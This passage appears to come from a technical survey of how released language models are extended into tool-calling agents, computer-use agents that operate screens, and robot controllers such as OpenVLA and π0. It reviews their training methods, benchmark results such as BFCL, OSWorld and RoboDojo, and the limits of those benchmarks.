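The model did not recover its ability to refrain from calling tools when none was appropriate. Irrelevance detection fell from 95.8% to 21.7% after the 100 examples, all of which contained tool calls, while the original Qwen3-32B scored 80.0%. The earlier 95.8% was high because the model made hardly any calls, not because it judged well when to call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in other models, some of which failed simple calls but scored almost perfectly on irrelevance detection.

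The search tool also supplied information that the model lacked. On ProofNet, a set of formal mathematics problems, the model solved 25.8% within 32 attempts, up from 21.5%. For 36 of the 48 problems it solved, the proof used a theorem that the model had never written without search. A search tool could likewise supply material that a developer filtered out of the training data.

### Reinforcement learning with live tools

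Other projects use reinforcement learning and reward tool calls that work. ToolRL (2025) showed that a model can learn to use tools from rewards alone, and ReTool (2025) trained a model to run code while it reasons. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss with tools to estimate the model's risks before release.

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues at IBM, 2026) builds 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, with 343 tools between them. Tool calls have lasting effects; for example, a transfer changes the account balance. Before a teacher model writes a request, software looks up what the service contains, so the request refers to accounts or products that exist there. The 13,517 training examples include cases where the model should ask a question or make no call.

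The reward gives credit for valid calls, for completing the required steps in order, and for the right tools and arguments. Rewarding completed steps alone would encourage a model to make as many calls as possible, so the researchers subtract a penalty:

penalty = α · max(0, n − B) / B, where B = n₀ + ⌈βn₀⌉

Here n is the number of calls the model makes, n₀ is the number the task needs, and α sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the model can make up to six calls without penalty on a task that needs four.

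The gains varied widely. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B gained 10.2 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B 0.1. But Granite gained 6.4 points on τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, so testing on a single benchmark can miss the effect of training.

Some of what models learn this way carries over to new tools. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports gains of 10.5 points on web search and 5.2 on memory without training data for either. In the *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025), training on examples raised the combined search and memory score from 8.9 to 10.0, and reinforcement learning raised it to 15.1, which is still low.

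Synthetic conversations have produced larger gains. *Close the Loop* (2025) generated them with several models playing different roles, and nearly doubled the multi-turn score of Qwen2.5-32B. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) added 6 to 25 points on BFCL, depending on the model.

| Project | Backbone | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
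| Zhang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | ToolQuery | 16.7% | 68.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B | ToolQuery | 40.0% | 68.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B | Webshop (online shopping) | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| Chung, Lin and colleagues | Goedel-Prover-V2 | BFCL v4, older single calls | 4.6% | 83.8% |
| *Close the Loop* | Qwen2.5-32B | BFCL v3, multi-turn | 32.0% | 59.0% |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | BFCL, multi-turn | 18.8% | 29.0% |
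| Abdelaziz and colleagues | Granite-4.1-8B | BFCL, multi-turn | 33.4% | 33.5% |

Training can also teach a model habits that lower its score on some tests. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score on ordinary multi-turn tasks from 34.0% to 58.0% but cut the score on parallel calls from 69.5% to 0.5%. The training environment always returned a result after each call, so the model learned to make one call at a time. In 95 of the 96 cases the developers examined, it made the missing call on the next turn.

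### Open models on the current version

Open-weight models do well on version 4, though the evidence is limited. LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* is an aggregator's list of eight models, not the official leaderboard. Its top three are open Qwen3.5 models, which score 72.9%, 72.2% and 68.5%, the last with only 27 billion weights.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, behind small open models with 27 billion and 9 billion weights. The researchers traced this ranking partly to the scoring. In two of the four groups of these tasks, a function or a detail is missing at first, and BFCL doesn't score the turn in which the model should notice this and wait.

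The researchers did their own scoring on 223 pairs of complete and incomplete requests. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and did not act on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, the best result of seven models. On the official score for the same tasks, it came sixth with 32.7%, while the 9-billion-weight model had 52.5%. The open models' lead on the official score is therefore poor evidence that they are better at acting only when a request is complete.

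The software used to run a model can also change its score. A model card on FriendliAI gives an unmodified model 34.8% on version 4 under one setup and 39.4% under another, while the developer's fine-tune of it scored about 55% under both. The comparison with EngGPT2 gave gpt-oss-20b zero on every parallel task because of a known fault in handling the model's output format. *Close the Loop* went back to version 3 because all the new items in version 4 returned zero in its tests. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) warns that its results may not match the official ones, partly because the benchmark keeps changing.

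### Errors over many steps

A model that is accurate on single calls can still fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
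| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Real agents can do better than the table, which assumes that errors are independent, because mistakes tend to cluster in hard tasks. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, because it finishes all of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones.

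Agents can also correct themselves, as V4 Flash did when it checked the button's coordinates. If a model with 95% accuracy per step repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

Long tasks are harder than the formula suggests, partly because an early wrong result can cause errors in every later step. They also need abilities that single calls barely test. Patil and colleagues list memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long-horizon reasoning as unsolved problems. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on BFCL's older single-call tests and still fail the multi-turn tasks.

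Single-call and multi-turn scores can move in opposite directions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a model started at 88.0% on the older single calls and 21.9% on multi-turn tasks. Fine-tuning it on uncleaned tool data lowered its single-call score by 57 points but raised its score on ordinary multi-turn tasks by 9.5 points. No value of p in the formula can produce that result, so testers have to measure long tasks directly, with the tools and scaffold that users are likely to have.

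## Building agents that operate computers

A computer-use agent takes screenshots as image input and uses the mouse and keyboard as its tools. It can use programs that nobody has connected to a model, because almost every program for people has a screen interface. Most builders start from a released vision-language model, which already accepts images, and fine-tune it to operate a screen. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports raising a 27-billion-weight open model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test, from 54.6 to 80.2. The best closed model in the paper's comparison scored 86.3.

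### From screenshot to click

The scaffold sends the model the user's instruction, a screenshot and a record of the earlier steps. The model replies with an action written as text, such as:

```
click(start_box=[490, 400])
```

The numbers give a position on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the scaffold calculates 490/1,000 × 1,920 = 941 and 400/1,000 × 1,080 = 432, and clicks there. It then takes a new screenshot and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is finished or when it reaches a step limit.

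Models give screen positions in different formats. Some early models had 1,000 extra tokens in their vocabulary, one for each grid position along an axis. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary decimals instead, such as (0.49, 0.40). With two decimal places, a model can only place the pointer in steps of 19 pixels across a full HD screen, about the width of a small icon, compared with about 2 pixels for a grid of 1,000.

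A model's action space is the set of actions it can choose from. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists clicks, long presses, typing, shell commands, calls to outside services and questions to the user. The agent can ask the user for confirmation before it makes a payment or handles sensitive data. Someone who runs the same weights in another scaffold can leave out the action for asking questions.

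Newer agents can also write a short program instead of a single action. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with sending a list of clicks, all of which the model has to choose before it sees the result of the first. A program can check whether a dialog box is open and close it if so, or repeat the same steps for every row of a table, without another call to the model.

### GUI grounding

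A model has to find a target on the screen before it can click on it. Tests of this ability, called GUI grounding, usually count an answer as correct if the point falls inside the target's box.

In January 2024, general models were very poor at finding the screen element an instruction referred to. Cheng and colleagues built a test called ScreenSpot, with more than 1,200 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. Alibaba's Qwen-VL scored 5.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 16.2%. The researchers then made a model called SeeClick by using LoRA to train Qwen-VL's vision encoder and language model on 1 million examples. Many came from about 300,000 web pages, where the page's code supplies the text and position of each element, so nobody had to label them by hand. SeeClick scored 53.4%. It found 78.0% of text targets on phones but only 32.5% of icons and other graphical controls on web pages.

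A month earlier, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CogAgent*, had adapted CogVLM-17B to take pictures of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels. Putting all 6,400 patches of such a picture through the backbone would take a lot of computation, so they kept the backbone's 224-pixel input and added a second, smaller encoder for the large picture. Cross-attention feeds that encoder's output into every layer of the backbone. The training data included 400,000 web page screenshots with 140 million questions and answers about their elements. For the first 20,000 of 60,000 pretraining steps, the researchers trained only the new parts, which hold 3.5% of the model's weights. CogAgent scored 47.4% on ScreenSpot.

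ScreenSpot was too easy, partly because some of its desktop pictures were cropped. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 instructions on full screens of professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. The average target takes up 0.07% of the picture, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. In the 448-by-448-pixel images that SeeClick receives, a target of that size would cover about 140 pixels, less than one 14-by-14 patch. CogAgent scored 7.7% on the new test. The best model at the time, OS-Atlas-7B, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on a large set of screen elements, scored 18.9%.

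Later backbones started with higher scores. According to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.8% before outsiders gave it any screen-specific training. Reinforcement learning with 18,500 examples raised its score by 11.9 points, to 38.7%. The same method reached 52.8% when it started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance had already trained to use screens, so the earlier training added about 14 points.

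### One model or two

A builder can also divide the work between a planner, which chooses what to click, and a grounding model, which finds it on the screen. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the planner for OS-Atlas-7B. GPT-4o identifies panels of the screen that probably contain the target, and OS-Atlas's predictions help rank them. The software crops the picture to the top-ranked area and repeats the search until the area is small enough for OS-Atlas to pick a point. GPT-4o then checks the point. This raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 48.1% with no additional training. *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) also pairs a general model with a small grounding model.

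In mid-2025, systems with several components clearly outperformed single models on whole tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified by itself, while two agent frameworks that used o3 scored 53.1% and 56.0%. The leading framework, CoACT-1, scored 60.8%, compared with 43.9% for the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4. Single models have since overtaken those results (see the 2026 scores below).

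The divided design also works with a text-only planner, as in Morishige's test of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### OSWorld and the agents of 2025

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux and a task, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the machine is in the right state. When the test came out in 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to systems-analysis.ru. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the test, addressed more than 300 reported problems and released the revised version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The human score comes from the original version, so an agent that scores above 72% on the new one has not necessarily overtaken people.

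Several teams trained agents on whole tasks as well as single clicks. Aguvis (2024) started from Qwen2-VL and learned grounding first, then planning. Microsoft trained Fara-7B (2025) from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic website sessions. XLANG Lab released OpenCUA in August 2025 with AgentNet, a collection of recorded human sessions. The largest OpenCUA model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists a preview of the open model OpenCUA-72B at 44.9%, just above Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9%, both with a limit of 50 steps. A July 2025 version of UI-TARS scored 41.8% with 100 steps. The newest closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was still ahead of OpenCUA-72B because it scored 42.9% with only 15 steps.

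### The strongest open agents of 2026

Yu and colleagues ran many models in the same setup in November 2026. The table shows the specialised agents, all open-weight, and three general models for comparison.

| Model | Type | Weights | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | Open agent | 32 billion | 58.1 |
| OpenCUA | Open agent | 72 billion | 59.3 |
| EvoCUA-1.5 | Open agent | 32 billion | 62.9 |
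| ScaleCUA | Open agent | 9 billion | 69.8 |
| UI-Mate | Open agent | 27 billion | 77.6 |
| CUA-Master | Open agent | 27 billion | 80.2 |
| Qwen-CUA | Open agent | 397 billion | 84.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open general model | 2.8 trillion | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed general model | Not published | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed general model | Not published | 86.3 |

OpenCUA scored 14 points higher here than on Yutori's list. Yutori listed a preview version, but differences in scaffold and step limit may also have contributed to the gap.

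Differences of a point or two at the top of the table mean little. Chance alone can move a score on about 360 tasks by roughly two points, and the research group Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. Most of the tasks are also short, with a median of six actions and only 12% needing more than 20.

Harder tests separate the models more clearly. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. WeaveBench and Agents' Last Exam let agents combine the screen with a command line. CUA-Master is built on Qwen3.5-27B, so comparing the first two columns below shows the effect of its training.

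| Test | Qwen3.5-27B, unmodified | CUA-Master | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 64.2 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 55.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 28.3 |

An assessor who tested only the released backbone on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam would have found almost no ability. The training also raised scores on other operating systems, from 40.7 to 56.2 on a Windows test and from 30.4 to 43.0 on a Mac test.

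The gap to the best closed model in November was probably larger than the table shows. Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the time of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested both models on part of OSWorld 2.0, using only the screen, and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.4 points higher.

This kind of training takes far more resources than training a connector does. Yu and colleagues used 128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and their system can run more than 2,000 virtual machines at once. The finished model can run on a single machine with eight GPUs.

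### Teaching GLM-5.2 to click

All of these agents were built on models that already accepted images. GLM-5.2 did not, so its users needed to add image input, which Baseten's connector provided, and the ability to decide where to click based on a screenshot.

A developer called 0xSero worked on the second problem with a new connector. The training data for 0xSero's *fable-glm-vision* consisted of 30,800 examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the correct click. The developer removed 224 of the 256 experts from GLM-5.2's layers, compressed the rest and kept them frozen. After about 800 steps, the loss had not shown the sudden drop that Baseten saw. The model page gives no accuracy figure.

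*GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), dated 19 July, reports test results for a later checkpoint. Its training continued from the screenshot training with 85,000 additional pictures of art, design, colours and hardware. On 50 test screenshots, the model produced 46 clicks in the correct format, which missed the target by an average of 564 units on a 999 by 999 grid.

The model page says the clicks land in the right general region, but its figures do not support this. Two random points on such a grid are about 521 units apart on average. If targets were spread evenly over the screen, always clicking in the middle would miss by only about 382 units on average. Four of the 46 clicks came within 100 units of the target, compared with about one expected from random clicking. This is a faint sign of learning, but with so few clicks it could be luck.

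The experiment is weak evidence of what the full GLM-5.2 could learn. Training was unfinished, most of the pictures were not screenshots, and seven-eighths of the backbone's experts had been removed. Removing experts also changes the model, so Z.ai's text results do not apply to this version, even though its remaining weights stayed frozen.

Another retrofit, *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision*, combines Baseten's connector with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2. In a spot check, it read the headline and warning text in a very large image, and it named a highlighted interface element when the question was precise. Its page reports that function calls work but includes no test of clicking.

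None of these releases demonstrates reliable clicking. A builder can still use GLM-5.2 to operate a computer by getting coordinates from a separate grounding model or by giving the model a command line, which needs no coordinates.

### Where the gains come from

Grounding data produced the first large gain, SeeClick's 48-point improvement. By July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recorded human sessions.

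Yu and colleagues used tutorial videos from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili instead. Their software looks for moments when the narrator mentions an action, such as "click" or "drag", and the picture changes at about the same time. A language model then works out what the person did. The software breaks the resulting tasks into small operations, recombines them into new tasks and has an agent attempt these on virtual machines. If the agent makes a mistake, the machine returns to a state saved just before it, and the agent tries again with a hint. For tasks made of 40 operations across three programs, this raised the share of successful attempts from 14.6% to 49.8%. The final fine-tuning set had about 115,000 tasks.

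Using stronger models to label the data also produced better agents, but using each version of CUA-Master to label data for the next gave only limited gains. Some of the improvement therefore comes from other, more capable models. Estimates of what outsiders could do with a release should account for the other models they can use.

Reinforcement learning helped most on long tasks. CUA-Master's training ended with reinforcement learning on 12,000 tasks, which added about 15 points on both OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. By then, the earlier fine-tuning had nearly stopped improving results on simpler tasks.

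Higher step limits can raise scores without any training. In XLANG Lab's tests, o3 scored 9.1% with the smallest limit and 23.0% with the largest. But a better-trained agent may need fewer steps. CUA-Master took 19 steps per task on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 32 for its backbone.

Access to a command line can matter as much as training. Zhou and colleagues tested unmodified models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet connection. The scores include partial credit. In the last column, the model can write programs that combine clicks with shell commands, and it decides when to take a new screenshot.

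| Model | Screen only | Screen and shell | Full setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |

The weaker models gained the most. GLM-5.3-Flash more than doubled its score with no change to its weights, and three-quarters of that gain came with shell access. It trailed Claude Opus 5 by 31 points with only the screen and by 5 points with the full setup.

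The same effect means that a high OSWorld score is not always evidence that a model is good at using the screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes an OSWorld-Verified setup in "screenshot-only mode" that also includes a shell and a file editor.

### Where agents still fail

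Long tasks remain the main difficulty. Even with the full setup, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 46.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash fully completed 29.3%. When Yu and colleagues collected data, agents that could return to saved states succeeded in 95.4% of attempts at tasks with five operations in one program, but in only 18.7% of attempts at tasks with 50 operations across eight programs.

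Screenshots also make it hard for a program to check its own work. The program can't directly read from a picture whether a button is enabled or what a text field contains, so it often has to call the model again. Zhou and colleagues' system for real computers also reads the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers. The agent can operate those elements directly, without coordinates.

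An agent on a real computer, unlike one in a virtual machine, may have to share the machine with its user, work in background windows and respond to changing requests. Zhou and colleagues gave models four tasks on a real Mac, and Qwen3.8-Max completed fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra while using 19.4 times as many reasoning tokens. Qwen reasoned at length about simple operations and had trouble adapting to conditions on the machine. Four tasks are too few for a reliable ranking, but the results suggest that benchmark scores can miss large differences in how well agents work on a user's own computer.

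## Building robot controllers on released language models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a released vision-language model on recordings of robots doing tasks. Computer-use agents are trained in a similar way, but the numbers they output are screen coordinates, written as text, rather than movements of a robot arm.

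### From Llama 2 to OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a controller built on Prismatic-7B, a version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that already accepted images. Prismatic has two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, with about 600 million weights in total. SigLIP mainly captures what an object is, and DINOv2 adds finer detail about where things are. A small connector converts their combined output into input for Llama 2.

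OpenVLA then trained all the weights on 970,000 recorded episodes, each a single run at a task. The episodes come from Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than 70 robot datasets. At each step the model receives one picture and the instruction, and it outputs seven numbers. Three are changes in the gripper's position, three are changes in its rotation, and one opens or closes it.

Llama 2 outputs tokens, so OpenVLA converts each robot action into tokens. For each of the action's seven dimensions, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. It then overwrites the 256 least used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, one for each bin number.

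Suppose the range for forward movement is −20 to +20 millimetres per step (an invented range, for illustration). Each bin is 40 / 256 = 0.15625 mm wide. A recorded movement of 7.3 mm falls into this bin:

(7.3 + 20) / 0.15625 = 174.72, rounded down to 174

In training, the correct output is the token for bin 174. When the finished model outputs that token, the software converts it back to the middle of the bin:

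−20 + (174 + 0.5) × 0.15625 = 7.27 mm

The rounding error is 0.03 mm, and inside the range it cannot exceed half a bin, or 0.08 mm. A 25 mm movement is outside the range, so it would go into the last bin and be decoded as 19.9 mm. Once the model has produced all seven tokens, the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

Training took 21,500 hours of A100 time, about 100 times as much as LLaVA-1.5. That would cost about $61,000 at the rate paid in the weekend project that gave gpt-oss-20b image input. Adapting the finished model to a new robot with LoRA and 50 to 150 demonstrations of a task took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, or about $40 at most. The adapted model succeeded in 68.2% of 33 trials, compared with 69.7% after full fine-tuning.

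### The comparison with RT-2-X

RT-2-X is a closed model from Google DeepMind with 55 billion weights. The OpenVLA paper compares OpenVLA with RT-2-X on two real robots, along with RT-1-X and Octo, two small controllers that do not build on a vision-language model. Every model was tested from the same starting positions.

| Robot | Tasks | Trials per model | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
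| WidowX arm | 17 | 170 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| Google's mobile robot | 12 | 60 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

The reported 16.5-point lead over RT-2-X is an average over all 230 trials. Most of it comes from the WidowX arm. The gap on Google's robot is small enough to be due to chance, and on that robot's seven tasks with unseen objects, backgrounds or instructions, both models succeeded in 29 of 35 trials.

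The WidowX gap probably has more to do with the data than with the backbones. The recordings for that arm begin with an action that does nothing. OpenVLA was trained without these actions, but RT-2-X was trained on them and often froze. The OpenVLA paper worked around this by always using RT-2-X's second most likely action, but suggests that retraining it on clean data would work better. OpenVLA was also trained on almost three times as many episodes as RT-2-X.

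### Separate action networks

OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on a gaming GPU, while some robots need 50. Slow output can cause failures. A compressed copy that produced 1.2 actions per second succeeded in 58.1% of trials, compared with 71.3% for the original. The difference disappeared when the robot finished each movement before the model computed the next.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's action tokens with a small network that outputs the action values directly. Many newer controllers add a larger network, often called an action expert, that generates a series of movements at once.

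The best-known robot controllers built on released language models are π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), the backbone of π0.5 is PaliGemma, a Google model that combines the SigLIP encoder with a 2-billion-weight Gemma language model, and its action network has 300 million weights. The paper's own version of π0.5 outputs 30 movements at a time, enough for one second.

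In the π design, the action network and the backbone exchange information at every attention layer, according to *APT* (2026). In NVIDIA's GR00T design, the action network reads only the output of the backbone's last layer, through cross-attention. SmolVLA uses a much smaller backbone, SmolVLM. Backbones usually have 500 million to 7 billion weights, and most have between 2 and 4 billion, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

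The π models train their action networks with flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random numbers into sensible movements in small steps. For each recorded movement a, the training software draws random noise ε and mixes the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

The network receives the mixture x, the proportion t and the backbone's information about the scene, and it learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. To produce a movement, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step opposite to the predicted direction.

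If the right movement is 7 mm and the noise is −3, the direction is −3 − 7 = −10. Each of ten steps subtracts one-tenth of the direction, which adds 1, so the value goes from −3 to 7. The real calculation does this for every number in the series of movements at once. Different noise can lead to different valid movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network trained to output a single best guess may average the two and hit the obstacle.

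The randomness also makes testing harder. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that π0's success rate from the same starting scene could vary by as much as 20 points either way between runs.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison is Chen, Chen and colleagues' *RoboDojo* (2026). It trained 30 controllers on about 100 demonstrations per task and tested most of them 150 times on each of 42 simulated tasks. It also tested ten of them on 18 tasks using three types of real two-armed robot, with 10 trials per task. For comparison, human operators controlled the same robots remotely.

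| Controller | Simulated tasks completed | Real tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | Not tested |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| π0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| SmolVLA (trained on one task at a time) | 0.9% | Not tested |
| OpenVLA with direct number output | 0.02% | Not tested |
| Human operators | 76.0% | 100% |

Eight of the simulated tasks were absent from the training data, although the data covered the skills they need. The best controller had a 1.7% success rate on these tasks. Switching to unfamiliar scenes, with different lighting, background, objects and clutter, lowered π0.5's score, which gives partial credit, from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100.

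Controllers do better with more data on a fixed set of tasks. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* has 100 simulated household tasks, and entrants could train on 200 demonstrations of each. The tests use the same tasks with new arrangements of objects. A controller's score is the share of a task's goals that it achieves, averaged over all tasks. The 2025 winner, built on π0.5, scored 0.260 on 50 tasks. The system in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came second in 2026 with 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its 2,000 test episodes. The team built it on Cosmos 3, a model that predicts future video as well as actions.

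*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a slightly higher score of 0.641 on the challenge's public test set. The developers also tested the project's action model on real robots, without the reasoning system, on 12 tabletop tasks with 20 trials each. It succeeded in 57.9% of trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. The developers have promised to release the models.

### How much the backbone contributes

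Zhang and colleagues turned nine vision-language models into controllers using one recipe that adds less than 1% new weights. They then froze parts of some models or restarted training from random weights. Calvin, one of their simulated tests, counts how many of five consecutive tasks a controller completes. SimplerEnv measures success on four tasks, with 24 trials each.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: Calvin | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SimplerEnv | PaliGemma: Calvin | PaliGemma: SimplerEnv |
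|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights fine-tuned | 4.06 | 46.8% | 3.51 | 55.3% |
| Word embeddings frozen | 3.87 | 49.0% | 3.49 | 52.3% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 2.82 | 25.5% | 0.50 | 13.3% |
| Random starting weights | 1.77 | 18.2% | 1.13 | 14.5% |

Pretraining clearly matters, since the controllers did far worse when they started from random weights. But the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the language model, because the random start also erased the vision encoder's training, and freezing the word embeddings left all the language model's layers free to change. A cleaner test would reset only those layers.

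A backbone's size and general ability did not reliably predict how well it would work as a robot controller. On SimplerEnv, the smallest model, Kosmos-2 with 1.7 billion weights, scored 60.4%, and the largest, with 31 billion, scored 44.8%. Scores on ordinary image-question tests predicted results on Calvin but not on the other two robot tests. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found that stronger backbones generally did make better controllers, but its comparison of pretrained models covers only two generations of Qwen. *OpenVLA* found that a controller built on LLaVA beat one built on IDEFICS-1, another vision-language model, by 35 points on five tasks that required picking the object named in the instruction.

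Language pretraining may help robot controllers most with following instructions. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) initialized the action network with a vision-language model's weights instead of random ones. The resulting controllers succeeded more often, and the action network gave about four times as much attention to the instruction.

Other results suggest that a controller doesn't need a language backbone. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) built a controller on a pretrained video generator and reached 97.5% on LIBERO, a simulated test much easier than RoboDojo. The same design reached 71.2% when trained from random weights. The method also worked with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

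Larchenko and colleagues' controller takes no text input. They replaced the written instructions with a trained vector for each of the 100 tasks and deleted all but 256 of Gemma's 257,152 token embeddings. The controller still scored 0.392 in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. This design works only for a fixed list of tasks, but it shows that some controllers need little of a language model's original function.

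Robot data made a large difference in the OpenVLA team's own experiments. They fine-tuned several models on six tasks with a new robot arm and ran 99 trials of each:

- OpenVLA, with its training on 970,000 robot episodes, succeeded in 67.2%.
- Prismatic, the same backbone without that training, succeeded in 43.4%.
- Diffusion Policy, a controller trained from scratch with no language backbone, also succeeded in 43.4% when it received the same inputs as OpenVLA.

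With so few demonstrations, the Llama 2 backbone gave no overall advantage until it had trained on data from other robots. In another test, training on only one robot dataset instead of the full collection lowered success from 76.3% to 45.6% over 80 trials. By contrast, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, describe the backbone's original pretrained representation as a key source of a controller's performance, though they also found that training on robot data improved it further.

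The released language weights therefore account for only part of these controllers' performance, and probably the smaller part when it comes to movement. Developers can also choose among many pretrained backbones, so if Meta had not released Llama 2, robot builders could have gotten nearly all of what it provided from another model.

### Control through tools, without robot training

A language model can also control a robot through a scaffold, and then its general ability matters much more. Larchenko and colleagues gave OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra three tools, one to return camera images, one to give the position in space of any pixel, and one to move the robot towards a goal. Astra practised on training versions of each task and kept notes, but its weights stayed fixed.

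On 14 tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 and the team's trained controller averaged 0.108. The team had picked tasks on which the trained controller was weak, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two compare on the other 86. A typical episode with Astra took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was computing, but events in a real kitchen would continue.

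The method is not limited to the strongest closed models. He and colleagues cite a system that gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tools for selecting and tracking points in the image. Without fine-tuning, the system averaged 0.445 on ten household tasks, with five trials each, but people had written a separate prompt for each task.

### Distance from the assessed configuration

Meta tested Llama 2 as a chat model, and its reports did not consider physical action. OpenVLA, a robot controller built on Llama 2, came out 11 months after Llama 2's release. By then, others had added image input to the model, changed its weights in two rounds of training and replaced part of its vocabulary with tokens for robot movements.

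Safety tests for chat models do not suit a robot controller. A reviewer can judge whether a chat answer is harmful by reading it, but cannot judge seven action tokens without knowing what is in front of the robot. The same forward movement could put down a cup or push it into someone's hand. OpenVLA's training data consists of robots carrying out tasks, so it contains no examples of a robot declining an instruction.

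Text results may also overstate how much of the original model's ability remains. *M²-VLA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on robot data often damages the backbone's ability to reason about images and language.

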